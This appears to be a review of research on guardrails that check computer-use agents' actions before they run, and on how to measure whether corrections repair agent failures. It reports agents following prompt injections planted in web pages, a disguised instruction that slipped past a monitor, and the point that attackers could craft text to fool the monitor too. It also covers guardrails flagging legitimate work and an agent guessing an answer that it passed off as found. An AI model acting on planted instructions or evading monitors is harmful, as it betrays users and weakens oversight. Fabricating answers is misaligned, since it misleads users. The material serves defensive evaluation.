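1. *Fast check.* A language model looks at the proposed action and answers whether it clearly serves the user's request, with one sentence of explanation. If the answer is yes, the agent goes ahead. In the online test described below, 45 per cent of actions passed this way, after 3.2 seconds on average.
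2. *Four-part analysis.* If the answer is no, the model looks for planted instructions on the screen, works out what the action does, predicts its result and finally judges whether it serves the request.
3. *Written feedback.* If the verdict is "misaligned", the agent receives the analysis together with the rejected action and an instruction to learn from the mistake.
4. *Revision.* The agent proposes another action, which goes through the same checks. If DeAction rejects that one too, the agent sees both attempts and both explanations before it tries again. The limit is three revisions.

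In one of Ning and colleagues' examples, a user wants to copy a code repository into the home folder, and the agent clicks to close a file window. DeAction correctly identifies that there is an advertisement on the screen, that the click isn't aimed at it, and that the click will close the window. But it then flags the click because the window might have been useful. This was a false alarm. The human annotators disagreed with the flag because the task needs a terminal, and closing the window clears the way to one.

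DeAction never receives the agent's reasoning as input, so a persuasive explanation can't affect its output. It tracks the run using short summaries, which a model writes after each action by comparing the screenshots from before and after. Each summary takes about 41 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a screenshot would take more than 1,000. The guardrail added an average of 7.2 seconds to each step, a quarter of the total time.

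### Detection scores

Ning and colleagues tested DeAction and two earlier systems, InferAct and Task Shield, on the labelled actions of MisActBench. Task Shield breaks the request and the proposed action into small instructions and compares them. The table covers GPT-5.1 Instant, which they used in the online test, and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which gave the best results. The false-alarm rates follow from the published precision and recall, and the last row is hypothetical.

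| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Aligned actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Shield, Instant | 51.4% | 88.8% | 0.65 | 66% |
| InferAct, Instant | 51.4% | 87.3% | 0.65 | 65% |
| DeAction, Instant | 73.4% | 86.4% | 0.79 | 25% |
| Task Shield, Thinking | 61.3% | 73.6% | 0.67 | 37% |
| InferAct, Thinking | 56.0% | 70.1% | 0.62 | 44% |
| DeAction, Thinking | 89.9% | 76.8% | 0.83 | 7% |
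| Flag every action | 44.2% | 100% | 0.61 | 100% |

With Instant, the three detectors catch about the same share of misaligned actions, but DeAction flags far fewer good actions. The two older systems do little better on F1 than a detector that flags everything. For InferAct, this is partly because Ning and colleagues applied it to every action, while Fang and colleagues designed it for only the few consequential ones. The first two clicks of a run reveal little about the task, so the task inferred from them will often differ from the request.

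DeAction detected 90 per cent of the actions that followed planted instructions, a higher share than for the agents' own mistakes. It missed some disguised instructions. In one case, a document instructed the agent to open ten terminals to download a dataset, and DeAction accepted this as part of the procedure.

*OSGuard* reports an independent test of DeAction on 324 new actions, which annotators labelled allowed, unrelated or unsafe. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its model, DeAction labelled only 58 per cent of the actions correctly, and it labelled only 21 per cent of the unsafe ones unsafe. It was much better at blocking the right actions, because it labelled many of the other unsafe actions "unrelated", which also blocks an action. The published scores imply that it blocked nearly four-fifths of the actions it should have blocked, including roughly three-quarters of the unsafe ones, and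 about 8 per cent of the allowed ones. The wrong label may still make the feedback less useful, since telling an agent that its action is irrelevant doesn't warn it of the danger.

### The online test

Offline scores don't show what happens after the guardrail flags something, so Ning and colleagues also ran three agents with the guardrail switched on. They tested attacks with RedTeamCUA, a benchmark in which web pages contain malicious instructions. They tested ordinary work with OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks, and allowed at most 15 steps per task. Programs supplied with the benchmarks, rather than the guardrail, checked the outcomes.

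One experiment compared DeAction with four other defences on OpenCUA-72B, an open-source agent. One is a system-prompt warning about planted instructions. PromptArmor has a model search each screenshot for such instructions and warn the agent about any it finds. Task Shield and InferAct flag actions and send the agent feedback, with up to three revisions, like DeAction. A language model wrote InferAct's feedback without access to the right answer, which removes the advantage InferAct had in its original experiment.

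| Agent | Defence | Attacks that succeed | User's task done under attack | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 60% | 44% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeAction | 6% | 76% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI CUA | None | 42% | 82% | 26.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | DeAction | 4% | 84% | 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | None | 32% | 48% | 39.0% |
| OpenCUA-72B | System-prompt warning | 24% | 52% | 38.3% |
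| OpenCUA-72B | PromptArmor | 26% | 44% | 35.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | Task Shield | 22% | 58% | 36.6% |
| OpenCUA-72B | InferAct | 22% | 70% | 36.5% |
| OpenCUA-72B | DeAction | 2% | 60% | 39.6% |

There were 50 attacked tasks, so each task counts for two percentage points. Across the three agents, attacks succeeded in 67 of 150 runs without a defence and in 6 with DeAction, a drop far too large to be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also completed 16 more of the users' tasks with DeAction. OpenAI CUA had less to gain because it already completed 82 per cent of users' tasks without a defence. Since 42 per cent of attacks on it also succeeded, it must have done what both the user and the attacker wanted in at least 24 per cent of those runs.

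DeAction stopped nearly every attack, but its lead over InferAct is smaller when completed tasks are also counted. InferAct let 11 attacks through and DeAction let through 1, but the agent completed 35 of the users' tasks with InferAct and 30 with DeAction. The five-task difference could easily be due to chance. When Ning and colleagues replaced the models for the fast check and the summaries with the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the agent completed 34 tasks with DeAction instead of 30, but 4 attacks succeeded instead of 1. Across all three agents, the cheaper version allowed 12 attacks, still a reduction of more than four-fifths.

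These attack rates don't represent what users normally face, because Ning and colleagues chose the 50 tasks on which attacks had succeeded most often against various agents. This left more room for improvement than average attacks would. The attackers had also written their instructions without knowing about DeAction. An attacker who knew that a second model was reading the screen could write instructions to mislead both models, and the ten-terminals example suggests that this can work.

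The OSWorld results are harder to interpret because Ning and colleagues took the undefended scores from the OSWorld leaderboard instead of rerunning them, so a difference of a few points could come from the setup. With the cheaper version of DeAction, OpenAI CUA's gain shrank from 4.7 points to 1.1, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's loss stayed about the same, at 2.6 points. DeAction's effect on success on ordinary tasks was probably too small to detect. The comparison among defences is more reliable because Ning and colleagues ran all of them. DeAction scored 1.3 points higher than the system-prompt warning and about 3 points higher than InferAct and Task Shield.

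Even a small loss on ordinary tasks can outweigh the gains under attack if attacks are rare. If the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are taken at face value, DeAction raises task completion by 32 points under attack and lowers it by 2.2 points otherwise, so the agent would complete more tasks overall only if more than about 6 per cent of them contained an attack this effective. A user might reasonably accept the loss anyway, since a successful attack can do much more damage than an unfinished task.

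### When misaligned actions are rare

On MisActBench, where 44 per cent of actions are misaligned, nearly three-quarters of DeAction's flags with GPT-5.1 Instant are right. The share must be lower in ordinary use, where misaligned actions are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 actions are misaligned, DeAction flags 43 of them at its recall of 86.4 per cent. If it also flags 25 per cent of the 950 aligned actions, it raises about 235 false alarms, and about 16 per cent of its flags (43 of 278) are right.

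| Share of actions misaligned | Precision with Instant | Precision with Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (MisActBench) | 73% | 90% |
| 10% | 28% | 56% |
| 5% | 16% | 37% |
| 1% | 3% | 10% |

The stronger model helps a lot because it raises fewer false alarms, even though it also misses more misaligned actions.

The calculation assumes that the false-alarm rate from MisActBench also applies to ordinary work, but the online test suggests that it does not. DeAction flagged only 15.9 per cent of all steps on OSWorld. Even if all of those flags were false alarms, they would make up 25 per cent of the aligned steps only if more than a third of all steps were misaligned, which is very unlikely on ordinary tasks. The aligned actions in MisActBench are probably harder to recognise as aligned than those in ordinary work, because many come from runs in which an attack succeeded, and because an annotator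 had removed simple steps such as waiting.

We can instead use the online flag rate of 15.9 per cent. Suppose again that 5 per cent of actions are misaligned and that DeAction catches 86.4 per cent of them. It then correctly flags 4.3 per cent of all actions, so about 27 per cent of its flags are right and 73 per cent are false alarms. If 10 per cent of actions were misaligned, about 54 per cent of the flags would be right.

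Most of DeAction's flags on ordinary OSWorld work were probably false alarms, although nobody has labelled the flagged steps. *OSGuard* includes 49 actions from ordinary OSWorld runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its annotators labelled all 49 as allowed. If those actions were a random sample, the true share of misaligned actions would probably be below 6 per cent, and at most a third of DeAction's flags would be right. However, the sample may not be random, and the other two agents may take misaligned actions more often.

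Some of them probably follow from DeAction's instructions, which count even closing an advertisement as a deviation from the user's task. That rule makes sense when a pop-up may be a trap, but people often close pop-ups to see the page underneath. Others come from misreading the screen. In one run, the agent correctly opened the Slide menu of a presentation program, and DeAction flagged the click because it mistook the position for that of the Window menu.

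### The 78 per cent that passed

Ning and colleagues count 78 per cent of flagged actions as corrected, 62 per cent after one revision and 16 per cent after two. They give no separate figure for the third revision. An action counted as corrected when DeAction itself accepted the revision.

This makes the correction rate nearly uninformative about ordinary work. On OSWorld it was 76 per cent. If 73 of every 100 flags were false alarms, as in the calculation above, the agent could reach 76 per cent by replacing 73 good actions with other good ones and repairing only 3 of the 27 bad ones. It probably repaired more than 3, but the correction rate doesn't show whether it did. First proposals on OSWorld passed 84 per cent of the time anyway, so it isn't surprising when a revision passes.

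DeAction also flagged nearly as many steps without an attacker (15.9 per cent) as with one (17.8 per cent), so most of its flags seem to have little to do with attacks. A ten-step run without an attacker would get about 1.6 flags on average. Yet the success rate barely changed, which suggests that most of these interruptions neither rescued a task nor ruined one, although rescued and ruined tasks may instead have cancelled out. The leaderboard scores aren't enough to tell which happened, because a fourfold table requires each task's result with and without the guardrail.

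The evidence that revisions corrected the agent's actions is better under attack, where the benchmark's own programs counted fewer successful attacks and more completed tasks. For ordinary work, people could label a sample of flagged actions and their revisions without knowing which came first. The share that changed from misaligned to aligned would be the true correction rate, and the share that changed from aligned to misaligned would measure how often revision did harm.

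### Revising compared with stopping

A guardrail could also end the run when it flags an action. In the fourfold table, stopping has a recovery rate of zero, since a run that ends early can't complete the task, and every false alarm on a run that would have succeeded counts as a disruption. If flags were independent, 82 per cent of ten-step runs would end early at DeAction's ordinary flag rate. Flags presumably cluster, so the real share would be lower, but a guardrail that flags this often is only usable if the agent may try again.

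Retries also give a misaligned agent more chances to get past the guardrail. DeAction with GPT-5.1 Instant misses 13.6 per cent of misaligned actions. If an agent made an initial proposal and three equally bad revisions, and each check were independent, at least one of the four would get past the guardrail 44 per cent of the time. In practice, agents often give up the bad action after feedback, so the increase should be much smaller.

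*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects. Its guardrail model, TS-Guard, has 7 billion parameters and checks each tool call before it runs. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an attack, and how safe the call is. In one version of the experiment, the agent received the analysis and judgments and could revise its plan. In the other, TS-Guard ran inside LlamaFirewall, a system that ends the run when it detects an attack.

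The agents tested were GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, both fairly old models. AgentDojo contains tasks such as banking and travel booking, with attacks planted in the data that the agent reads. Agent Security Bench (ASB) places attacks either in the user's request or in the results that tools return. All completion rates in the table are percentages of users' tasks completed under attack.

| Agent and test | Attacks: no guardrail | Attacks: stop | Attacks: revise | Tasks done: no guardrail | Tasks done: stop | Tasks done: revise |
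|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 26.9 | 20.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o, ASB request | 82.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 2.8 | 18.9 |
| GPT-4o, ASB tools | 80.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen, AgentDojo | 17.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 42.7 |
| Qwen, ASB request | 95.3 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 18.8 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen, ASB tools | 86.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 58.1 |

Revising raised the attack success rate by 0.2 to 1.5 points in all six rows, and the share of users' tasks completed by 2 to 26 points. That is a good trade unless the attacks are very damaging. For Qwen on AgentDojo, revising gained about eight completed tasks for each additional successful attack, which would not be worth it if the attack emptied a bank account.

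LlamaFirewall also filters incoming text with another model, so the version that stops the run has an extra defence and an extra source of false alarms. That filter could account for some of the difference in both columns. Stopping the run reduced task completion only slightly when the attack arrived in the results of ASB's tools, perhaps because the agent had often done the user's task by then.

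Revising sometimes reduced the number of steps as well. On AgentDojo, GPT-4o needed 3.8 steps per task with the guardrail and 6.4 without it, because it no longer took steps towards the attacker's goals. But the feedback made GPT-4o's input 36 per cent longer and Qwen's 89 per cent longer.

### What the agent is told

Mou and colleagues also tested whether the explanation matters. On ASB's tool attacks, they gave Qwen either TS-Guard's full output or only its safety rating for the proposed call. Attacks succeeded 86.5 per cent of the time without a guardrail, 26.0 per cent with the rating alone and 7.0 per cent with the full output. Most of the protection therefore came from the rating. However, only the full output increased task completion, to 58 per cent from about 52 per cent both without a guardrail and with the rating alone. When the explanation identifies the attacker's instruction,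 the agent can ignore it and continue with the user's request.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail with 4 billion parameters that blocks unsafe tool calls and tells the agent to reflect on its action, without giving the agent its reasons. The agent was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026.

| Test | Guardrail | Harm | Tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 25.1% | 89.7% |
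| AgentDojo | StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | None | 21.2% | 73.3% |
| AgentDyn | StepGuard | 9.3% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | None | 22.8 | 70.9% |
| AgentHarm | StepGuard | 3.4 | 52.8% |

On the first two benchmarks, harm is the share of attacks that succeed. AgentDyn resembles AgentDojo, but its tasks are longer and some of the instructions the agent finds along the way are legitimate and helpful. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful requests and scores how far it carries them out. The completion rate comes from separate harmless requests.

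On AgentDojo, the bare message worked about as well as ToolSafe's explanations had with GPT-4o. This doesn't show that explanations are useless, because both the guardrail and the agent were different. The newer agent already completed 90 per cent of tasks without help, which left little room for better feedback to improve the result. Running StepGuard with and without its reasons on the same agent would test whether explanations still matter. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare revising with stopping either.

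### False alarms in ordinary work

The worst of these results are on AgentHarm's harmless requests, where StepGuard cut completion by 18 points. Another guardrail, ShieldAgent, cut it from 70.9 to 18.7 per cent. ShieldAgent also had the lowest harm score of all, 1.3, so an evaluator who looked only at harm would have ranked it first.

Zheng and colleagues examined StepGuard's errors on their offline tests and found 307 false alarms. In 134 of these, the agent was using a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose. In another 79, the context contained something suspicious, such as a planted instruction, but the agent had handled it safely. In a further 64, StepGuard flagged clumsy work, such as inefficient planning, as dangerous.

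Reducing false alarms helps the agent complete more tasks even when the feedback stays the same. StepGuard's training gives extra weight to whichever type of action, safe or unsafe, the model currently judges less accurately. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered the false-alarm rate in the offline tests from 25 to 22 per cent. The agent's task completion rate rose by 5.4 percentage points on AgentDojo and 6.7 on AgentDyn, while the attack success rate rose by 0.3 points on each. Each version was trained only once, so retraining could give somewhat different numbers.

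Mou and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the guardrail model but kept the same loop of feedback and revision. On AgentDojo, TS-Guard left Qwen's completion rate at about 43 per cent, but ShieldAgent reduced it to 26 per cent. The published detection scores imply that TS-Guard flags about 7 per cent of safe calls on that benchmark, and ShieldAgent 54 per cent. The two models also write different feedback, so false alarms may not explain the whole gap, but they do explain why the same loop can help with one guardrail and do serious damage with another.

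Agents also seem to differ in how well they tolerate interruptions. On MisActBench, InferAct with GPT-5.1 Instant wrongly flags about 65 per cent of aligned actions, yet OpenCUA-72B lost only 2.5 points on OSWorld when paired with it. The false-alarm rate alone cannot predict how many points an agent will lose, so an evaluator has to test the specific agent and guardrail together.

### Harm without an attacker

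Planted instructions are easier for a guardrail to catch, because they usually put something visible on the screen that doesn't belong there. *OSGuard* tests the opposite case, in which nobody attacks the agent and the user's request is harmless. Its 45 tasks use original requests from OSWorld, but the surroundings contain something a careless agent could damage. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history. Deleting all the browser history is the quickest way to finish, but the agent should leave the rest of it alone.

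Claude Sonnet 4.5 did these tasks with and without a guardrail based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the most accurate of the four guardrails in *OSGuard*'s offline test. When the guardrail flagged an action, the agent received a brief explanation and could revise the action at most twice. If neither revision passed, the run ended.

Without the guardrail, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With it, the agent completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely, and 2 runs ended early. The same 45 tasks ran in both conditions, and three had different outcomes. One went from unsafe to safe, one from unsafe to ending early, and one from safe to ending early. With one recovery and one disruption, the number of safe completions did not change, but unsafe completions fell by two. With so few changes, chance could account for all of them.

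Better feedback would not have helped much here. The agent can only execute actions that the guardrail has approved, so in all 15 runs that still ended unsafely, the guardrail had approved every harmful action. Stopping at the first flag would have prevented those harms only if an earlier action had been flagged for some other reason. In the offline test, the same guardrail judged 80 per cent of all actions correctly, but only 50 per cent of those from these modified tasks. Deleting the whole browsing history looks like progress on the user's request, and the guardrail gives no correction when it fails to recognise the harm.

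## Separating the correction from a second attempt

An agent that fails a task may complete it on a second attempt, even without useful feedback. Any method that retries failed runs will therefore appear to repair some of them. To measure what a correction contributed, an evaluator has to know how many of the failed runs would have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction.

### Regression to the mean

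Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing each of 100 tasks, and it completes 50 and fails 50. After each failure, somebody sends it a blank message and lets it try again. It now completes about 25 of the tasks it had failed, so the blank message seems to fix half of the failures. But if the agent also repeated the 50 tasks it had completed, it would fail about 25 of those. Over all 100 tasks, the second round would produce about as many successes as the first.

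This is an example of regression to the mean. When we pick results because they were bad, some were bad partly through bad luck, which usually doesn't repeat.

Real agents' failures often disappear when the run is repeated. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) had small models do back-office work for a simulated online shop, such as paying compensation for late deliveries. It repeated each of 124 failed runs twice from the beginning and kept the 78 in which the agent failed at least once more. In the other 46 (37 per cent), the agent must have succeeded both times without help.

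Successes can be just as hard to reproduce. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied multi-agent systems, in which several LLM agents divide up the work, on 200 web tasks. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. At that rate, one round of reruns would turn about 28 of the 54 successes into failures. Plain reruns of 536 failed runs, with up to three attempts each, produced 37 successes. Counting only those 37 would make rerunning look helpful, although it may break nearly as many runs as it repairs.

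Luan and colleagues had set the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make it output its most probable next word. The systems still weren't repeatable, partly because the outside world changes too. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered a request in the original run and refused it in the repeat.

### Several tries at the same task

The effect grows with the number of attempts. If an agent has a 30 per cent chance of success and gets three extra attempts, stopping at the first success, its chance of succeeding at least once is

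1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76

This assumes the oracle stopping described earlier, in which somebody can recognise the success. It also assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are, mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. If the agent always completes 30 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 70, its success rate is also 30 per cent, but extra attempts add nothing. If it has a 60 per cent chance on half of the tasks and none on the rest, four attempts raise its success rate to 49 per cent. Earlier attempts in the same session also influence later ones, because the agent remembers them.

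The systems that Luan and colleagues tested completed 64 of 600 first runs, or 11 per cent. Three more attempts rescued 6.9 per cent of the failures. If every run had the same 11 per cent chance of success, they would have rescued 29 per cent. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the benefit of retrying from the average success rate and has to measure it on the same tasks.

### Comparison runs

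Different comparison runs rule out different explanations for an apparent repair.

| Comparison run | What the agent gets | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | A fresh start and no message | The agent was luckier the second time |
| Retry with an empty or irrelevant message | The same interruption without the advice | Any interruption would have helped |
| Original action replayed | Its own action again, from the restored state, then a free continuation | It would have recovered from that point anyway, or the restart itself helped |
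| Equal budget | As many attempts and tokens as the corrected agent | The extra work helped, whatever the advice said |

The second and third are placebo runs, which repeat the interruption or the retry but leave out the content of the correction.

The right placebo depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The message "That was wrong, try again" contains no advice, but the agent still learns from it that it failed. An evaluator measuring the effect of the whole correction should leave that verdict out of the placebo. The placebo should keep the verdict if the question is whether the explanation adds anything, as Mou and colleagues did when they gave an agent only their guardrail's safety rating.

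The placebo should also come from the same apparent sender as the real correction. If the real correction arrives as a user's message and the placebo as part of the agent's own notes, the comparison could measure the effect of the sender. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites an experiment that moved identical wrong claims from a model's own reasoning into messages from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The paper also describes placebo histories, which match the original in length but contain nothing relevant. These help to check whether a longer context alone changes the agent's behaviour.

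A correction may also work only because it arrives at the right moment. Giving the same advice at a random step would test this. Vasudev and colleagues checked their critic's timing in a similar way, using the random interruptions described earlier.

### Equal budgets

Methods that review and revise an answer use more computation than a single attempt, so they need to be compared with fresh attempts that use the same total amount. Olausson, Inala and colleagues made this comparison for code in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). With equal computation, having a model repair its own programs was often only modestly better than having it write new ones, and sometimes no better.

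Luan and colleagues extended this to agents. They ran 200 web tasks through three multi-agent systems, all using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and tried to repair the 536 failures. Three of the repair methods restarted the task and could make up to three attempts. The first gave no feedback. In the second, self-reflection, the system looked for possible mistakes in its failed answer before trying again. In the third, a separate critic agent reviewed the failed answer and gave advice.

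The other methods replayed the recorded run up to some step and let the system continue from there once. In the targeted version, a detector selected a suspicious step based on symptoms such as repeated actions or a broken constraint, and the system received an instruction suited to the symptom.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
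| Critic | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Replay from a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Replay from the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, with an instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

Self-reflection looks no better than simply trying again, although without the first row it would appear to repair one failure in 23. The budgets are equal only in attempts. The critic also needs a model call to write its advice, so self-reflection would probably look slightly worse in a comparison by tokens.

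Part of the plain rerun's lead may be undeserved. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and none of the methods retrieved the data. The systems with self-reflection and the critic reported that they couldn't determine the answer. The plain rerun guessed 30 per cent from general weather patterns, and the benchmark accepted the guess, though most users would prefer to be told that the answer couldn't be determined.

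The targeted method's 20.1 per cent is far above every comparison, even though it had only one attempt. But the random-step replay received no instruction, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the choice of step and how much from the instruction. A replay from a random step with the same kind of instruction would help to separate them. Luan and colleagues also tried the method only on failed runs, so we can't tell how many successful runs the detector would have interrupted and spoiled.

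### Replaying a run with one change

If an evaluator can restore a run to the moment before a mistake, the agent doesn't have to repeat the earlier steps. This removes much of the random variation, so any later difference has fewer possible causes. Three recent methods do this, but they differ in what they compare the changed run with.

#### DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a method for multi-agent systems, divides a failed run into trials, each beginning when the lead agent makes a new plan. For each trial, a language model suggests where things went wrong and rewrites either the lead agent's plan or its instruction to another agent. DoVer then restores the state at that point, inserts the new text and lets the system continue. It does this three times for each change.

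Agents using GPT-4o succeeded in 17.6 per cent of these continuations on two sets of questions that require web research and other tools. They succeeded in 27.5 per cent on a third, easier set and 49.0 per cent on school mathematics problems.

The main results include no plain retry and no replay with the original text, so the share due to chance is unknown. It could be substantial for the mathematics problems. The system solved 91 per cent of the 2,400 problems at the first attempt, so some of its failures may have been slips it wouldn't repeat.

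Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that review the final answer, neither of which repaired any of 26 failures. Those methods add feedback only at the end of the run, whereas DoVer restarted each failed run from about four places, three times each. This result suggests that late feedback is useless for these tasks, but the comparison doesn't measure how often the same dozen or so restarts would have succeeded with the original instructions.

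DoVer's results are also hard to interpret when the run still fails, because the agents often didn't carry out the new instruction. For example, DoVer told a web agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool to do that. Ma and colleagues classed between 29 and 67 per cent of trials on the three research sets as inconclusive. After they added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer could repair three failures that had been inconclusive, so the original suggestions in those cases may have been right.

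#### CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests every step of a single agent's failed run. A language model writes three replacements for each step, and a step counts as responsible for the failure if any of its replacements would have led to success. The paper reports repairs for 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7 per cent) across four benchmarks.

Bonagiri and colleagues ran the changed versions on only one benchmark, a set of short programming tasks, where CausalFlow repaired 201 failures. The other 354 repairs, almost two-thirds of the total, are based on predictions, not observations, of how the changed runs would have ended. These predictions may be right, but they may also overestimate replacements that merely look sensible.

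Counting a repair when any one of three replacements succeeds also makes chance repairs more likely. A ten-step run gets 30 replacements. If each independently had a 5 per cent chance of succeeding by luck, at least one would succeed 79 per cent of the time. A placebo version of CausalFlow would have the model rewrite each step without looking for a mistake, and would count repairs by the same rule.

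On the programming tasks, Self-Refine repaired 80.3 per cent of its failures and CausalFlow 41.2 per cent. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that CausalFlow's edits were smaller, which helps if the aim is to locate the mistake. (The published counts for CausalFlow on this benchmark, 523 passes and 488 failures, add up to more than the stated 947 tasks, so its rate is uncertain.)

The school mathematics results show why the choice of baseline matters. CausalFlow repaired 173 of 330 failures there, its best rate. But it requires the agent to write its work in a special format, which lowered the agent's accuracy from 88.1 to 75.0 per cent. The repairs brought accuracy back to 88.1 per cent, so a developer who adopted both the format and the repairs would have gained no accuracy.

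#### ReplayRCA and its placebo

ReplayRCA is a benchmark for the models that suggest repairs, and it uses a placebo throughout. Canale and Soulis started with the 78 repeated failures mentioned above. They replayed each from its first irreversible action and kept the 62 in which the agent recovered in at most one of five continuations. A diagnosing model then reads the whole run, learns that it failed, and chooses one step and one replacement action. The simulated shop returns to its exact state before that step, the replacement takes effect, and the original agent continues five times. In the placebo runs, the agent's own action takes effect at the same step, again with five new continuations. The score is

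score = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with 51.3 points and a 95 per cent interval from about 40 to 63. The lowest score was 32.3.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five in the placebo runs, which kept the original email. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent failed all five continuations. It succeeded in three of five placebo runs with the original refund, so the change had done harm. Without the placebo runs, the change would have looked like a repair that had no effect.

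The chance of recovering also depends on where the run restarts. When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at randomly chosen steps, the agents succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 3.5 per cent when the restart was at the first irreversible action. An early restart gives the agent another chance to read a document it missed, while a restart from the final action changes nothing. A placebo applied at a different step from the correction would therefore give the wrong baseline.

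Canale and Soulis describe the 27.7 per cent as the amount the placebo removes from every score. The published rates show that the placebo removed only 2 to 12 points, because the models chose steps from which the agents rarely recovered unaided. The subtraction still moves DeepSeek V4 Pro from fourth by raw success to ninth, although the differences between models are too small to be reliable.

The diagnosing models know that the run failed, which a guardrail would not. In a second test, five models watched the runs as they unfolded, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one irreversible action per run. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success on the 62 failing runs by 30.6 points in this test, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed the same runs afterwards. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between them.

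This second test also included 25 successful runs. The models interrupted between one and eight of them and did no measurable harm. However, Canale and Soulis had kept only successes that the agent repeated in at least four of five replays. A guardrail in ordinary use would also interrupt runs that were on course to succeed only narrowly, and those are probably easier to turn into failures.

The scores come from a single simulated shop, and 41 of the 62 failures come from one small agent. The scores also exclude most failures that go away without a correction. Applying a correction to every failure in the shop would produce more apparent repairs, and more of them would be due to chance. This problem gets worse with better agents. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeated failures from a stronger model, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but found only three in 210 runs. In replays without a correction, the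 model succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of continuations.

### Whether a restored run matches the original

Replay experiments assume that the restored run is a true copy of the original. DoVer and CausalFlow compare the corrected run with the recorded failure, so if the copy differs from the original, the effect of that difference will look like an effect of the correction. ReplayRCA's placebo is safer because the corrected and placebo runs start from the same restored state, so a flaw in the copy affects both. Even then, the result applies to the original run only if the copy matches it.

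Two papers from November 2026 examine how well restored runs match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used a simulated environment whose tools fail at random. They saved snapshots at 24 points and restored each one five times. A fixed program chose all further actions, so no language model could introduce variation. The five copies always behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time.

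The snapshots had left out the position in the random-number sequence that determined which tool calls would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched. Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the fault, and so would comparing final results, which were the same at all 24 points. Nobody has measured how much such mismatches change the behaviour of LLM agents.

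Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that agents operate by writing code. They reran the recorded code unchanged, twice with the recorded settings and twice while also resetting the random number generator before each step. The table shows how many runs matched the original both times under each condition.

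| What had to match | Recorded settings | Random numbers reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 | 70 |
| Test result only | 70 | 70 |

Under the strictest rule, the two methods differ by 26 runs, but most of this gap disappears if the printed output doesn't have to match. In 25 of the mismatched runs, the first difference in the output came from the expiry times of login tokens, the codes an app issues to signed-in users. One run was too slow to finish, so its final state is unknown under both methods.

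Even the strictest rule can miss a difference between copies that affects whether a correction works. Liu and Lu examined a run in which the agent had logged in 20 times, and which passed every check under both methods. The logins had produced 20 different tokens in the copy with the recorded settings, but the same token every time in the copy with the random numbers reset. Liu and Lu then had a program log out with the latest token and try to add a playlist with the first. This succeeded in the copy with 20 tokens but failed in the other, where logging out had cancelled the only token. A correction that told an agent to log out and continue could therefore work in one copy and fail in the other. This is a constructed case from an old version of AppWorld, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, and Liu and Lu did not test any repairs.

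Replaying a recorded reply from a live website shows the agent the same text, but it doesn't recreate the changes the agent had made to the site. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that their replays guarantee nothing about such changes unless someone also restores the site. Their replays reproduced the same kind of failure 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for complete reruns. However, 71 per cent of the replays restored only two or three recorded events, so many had little to reproduce.

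#### A reporting standard

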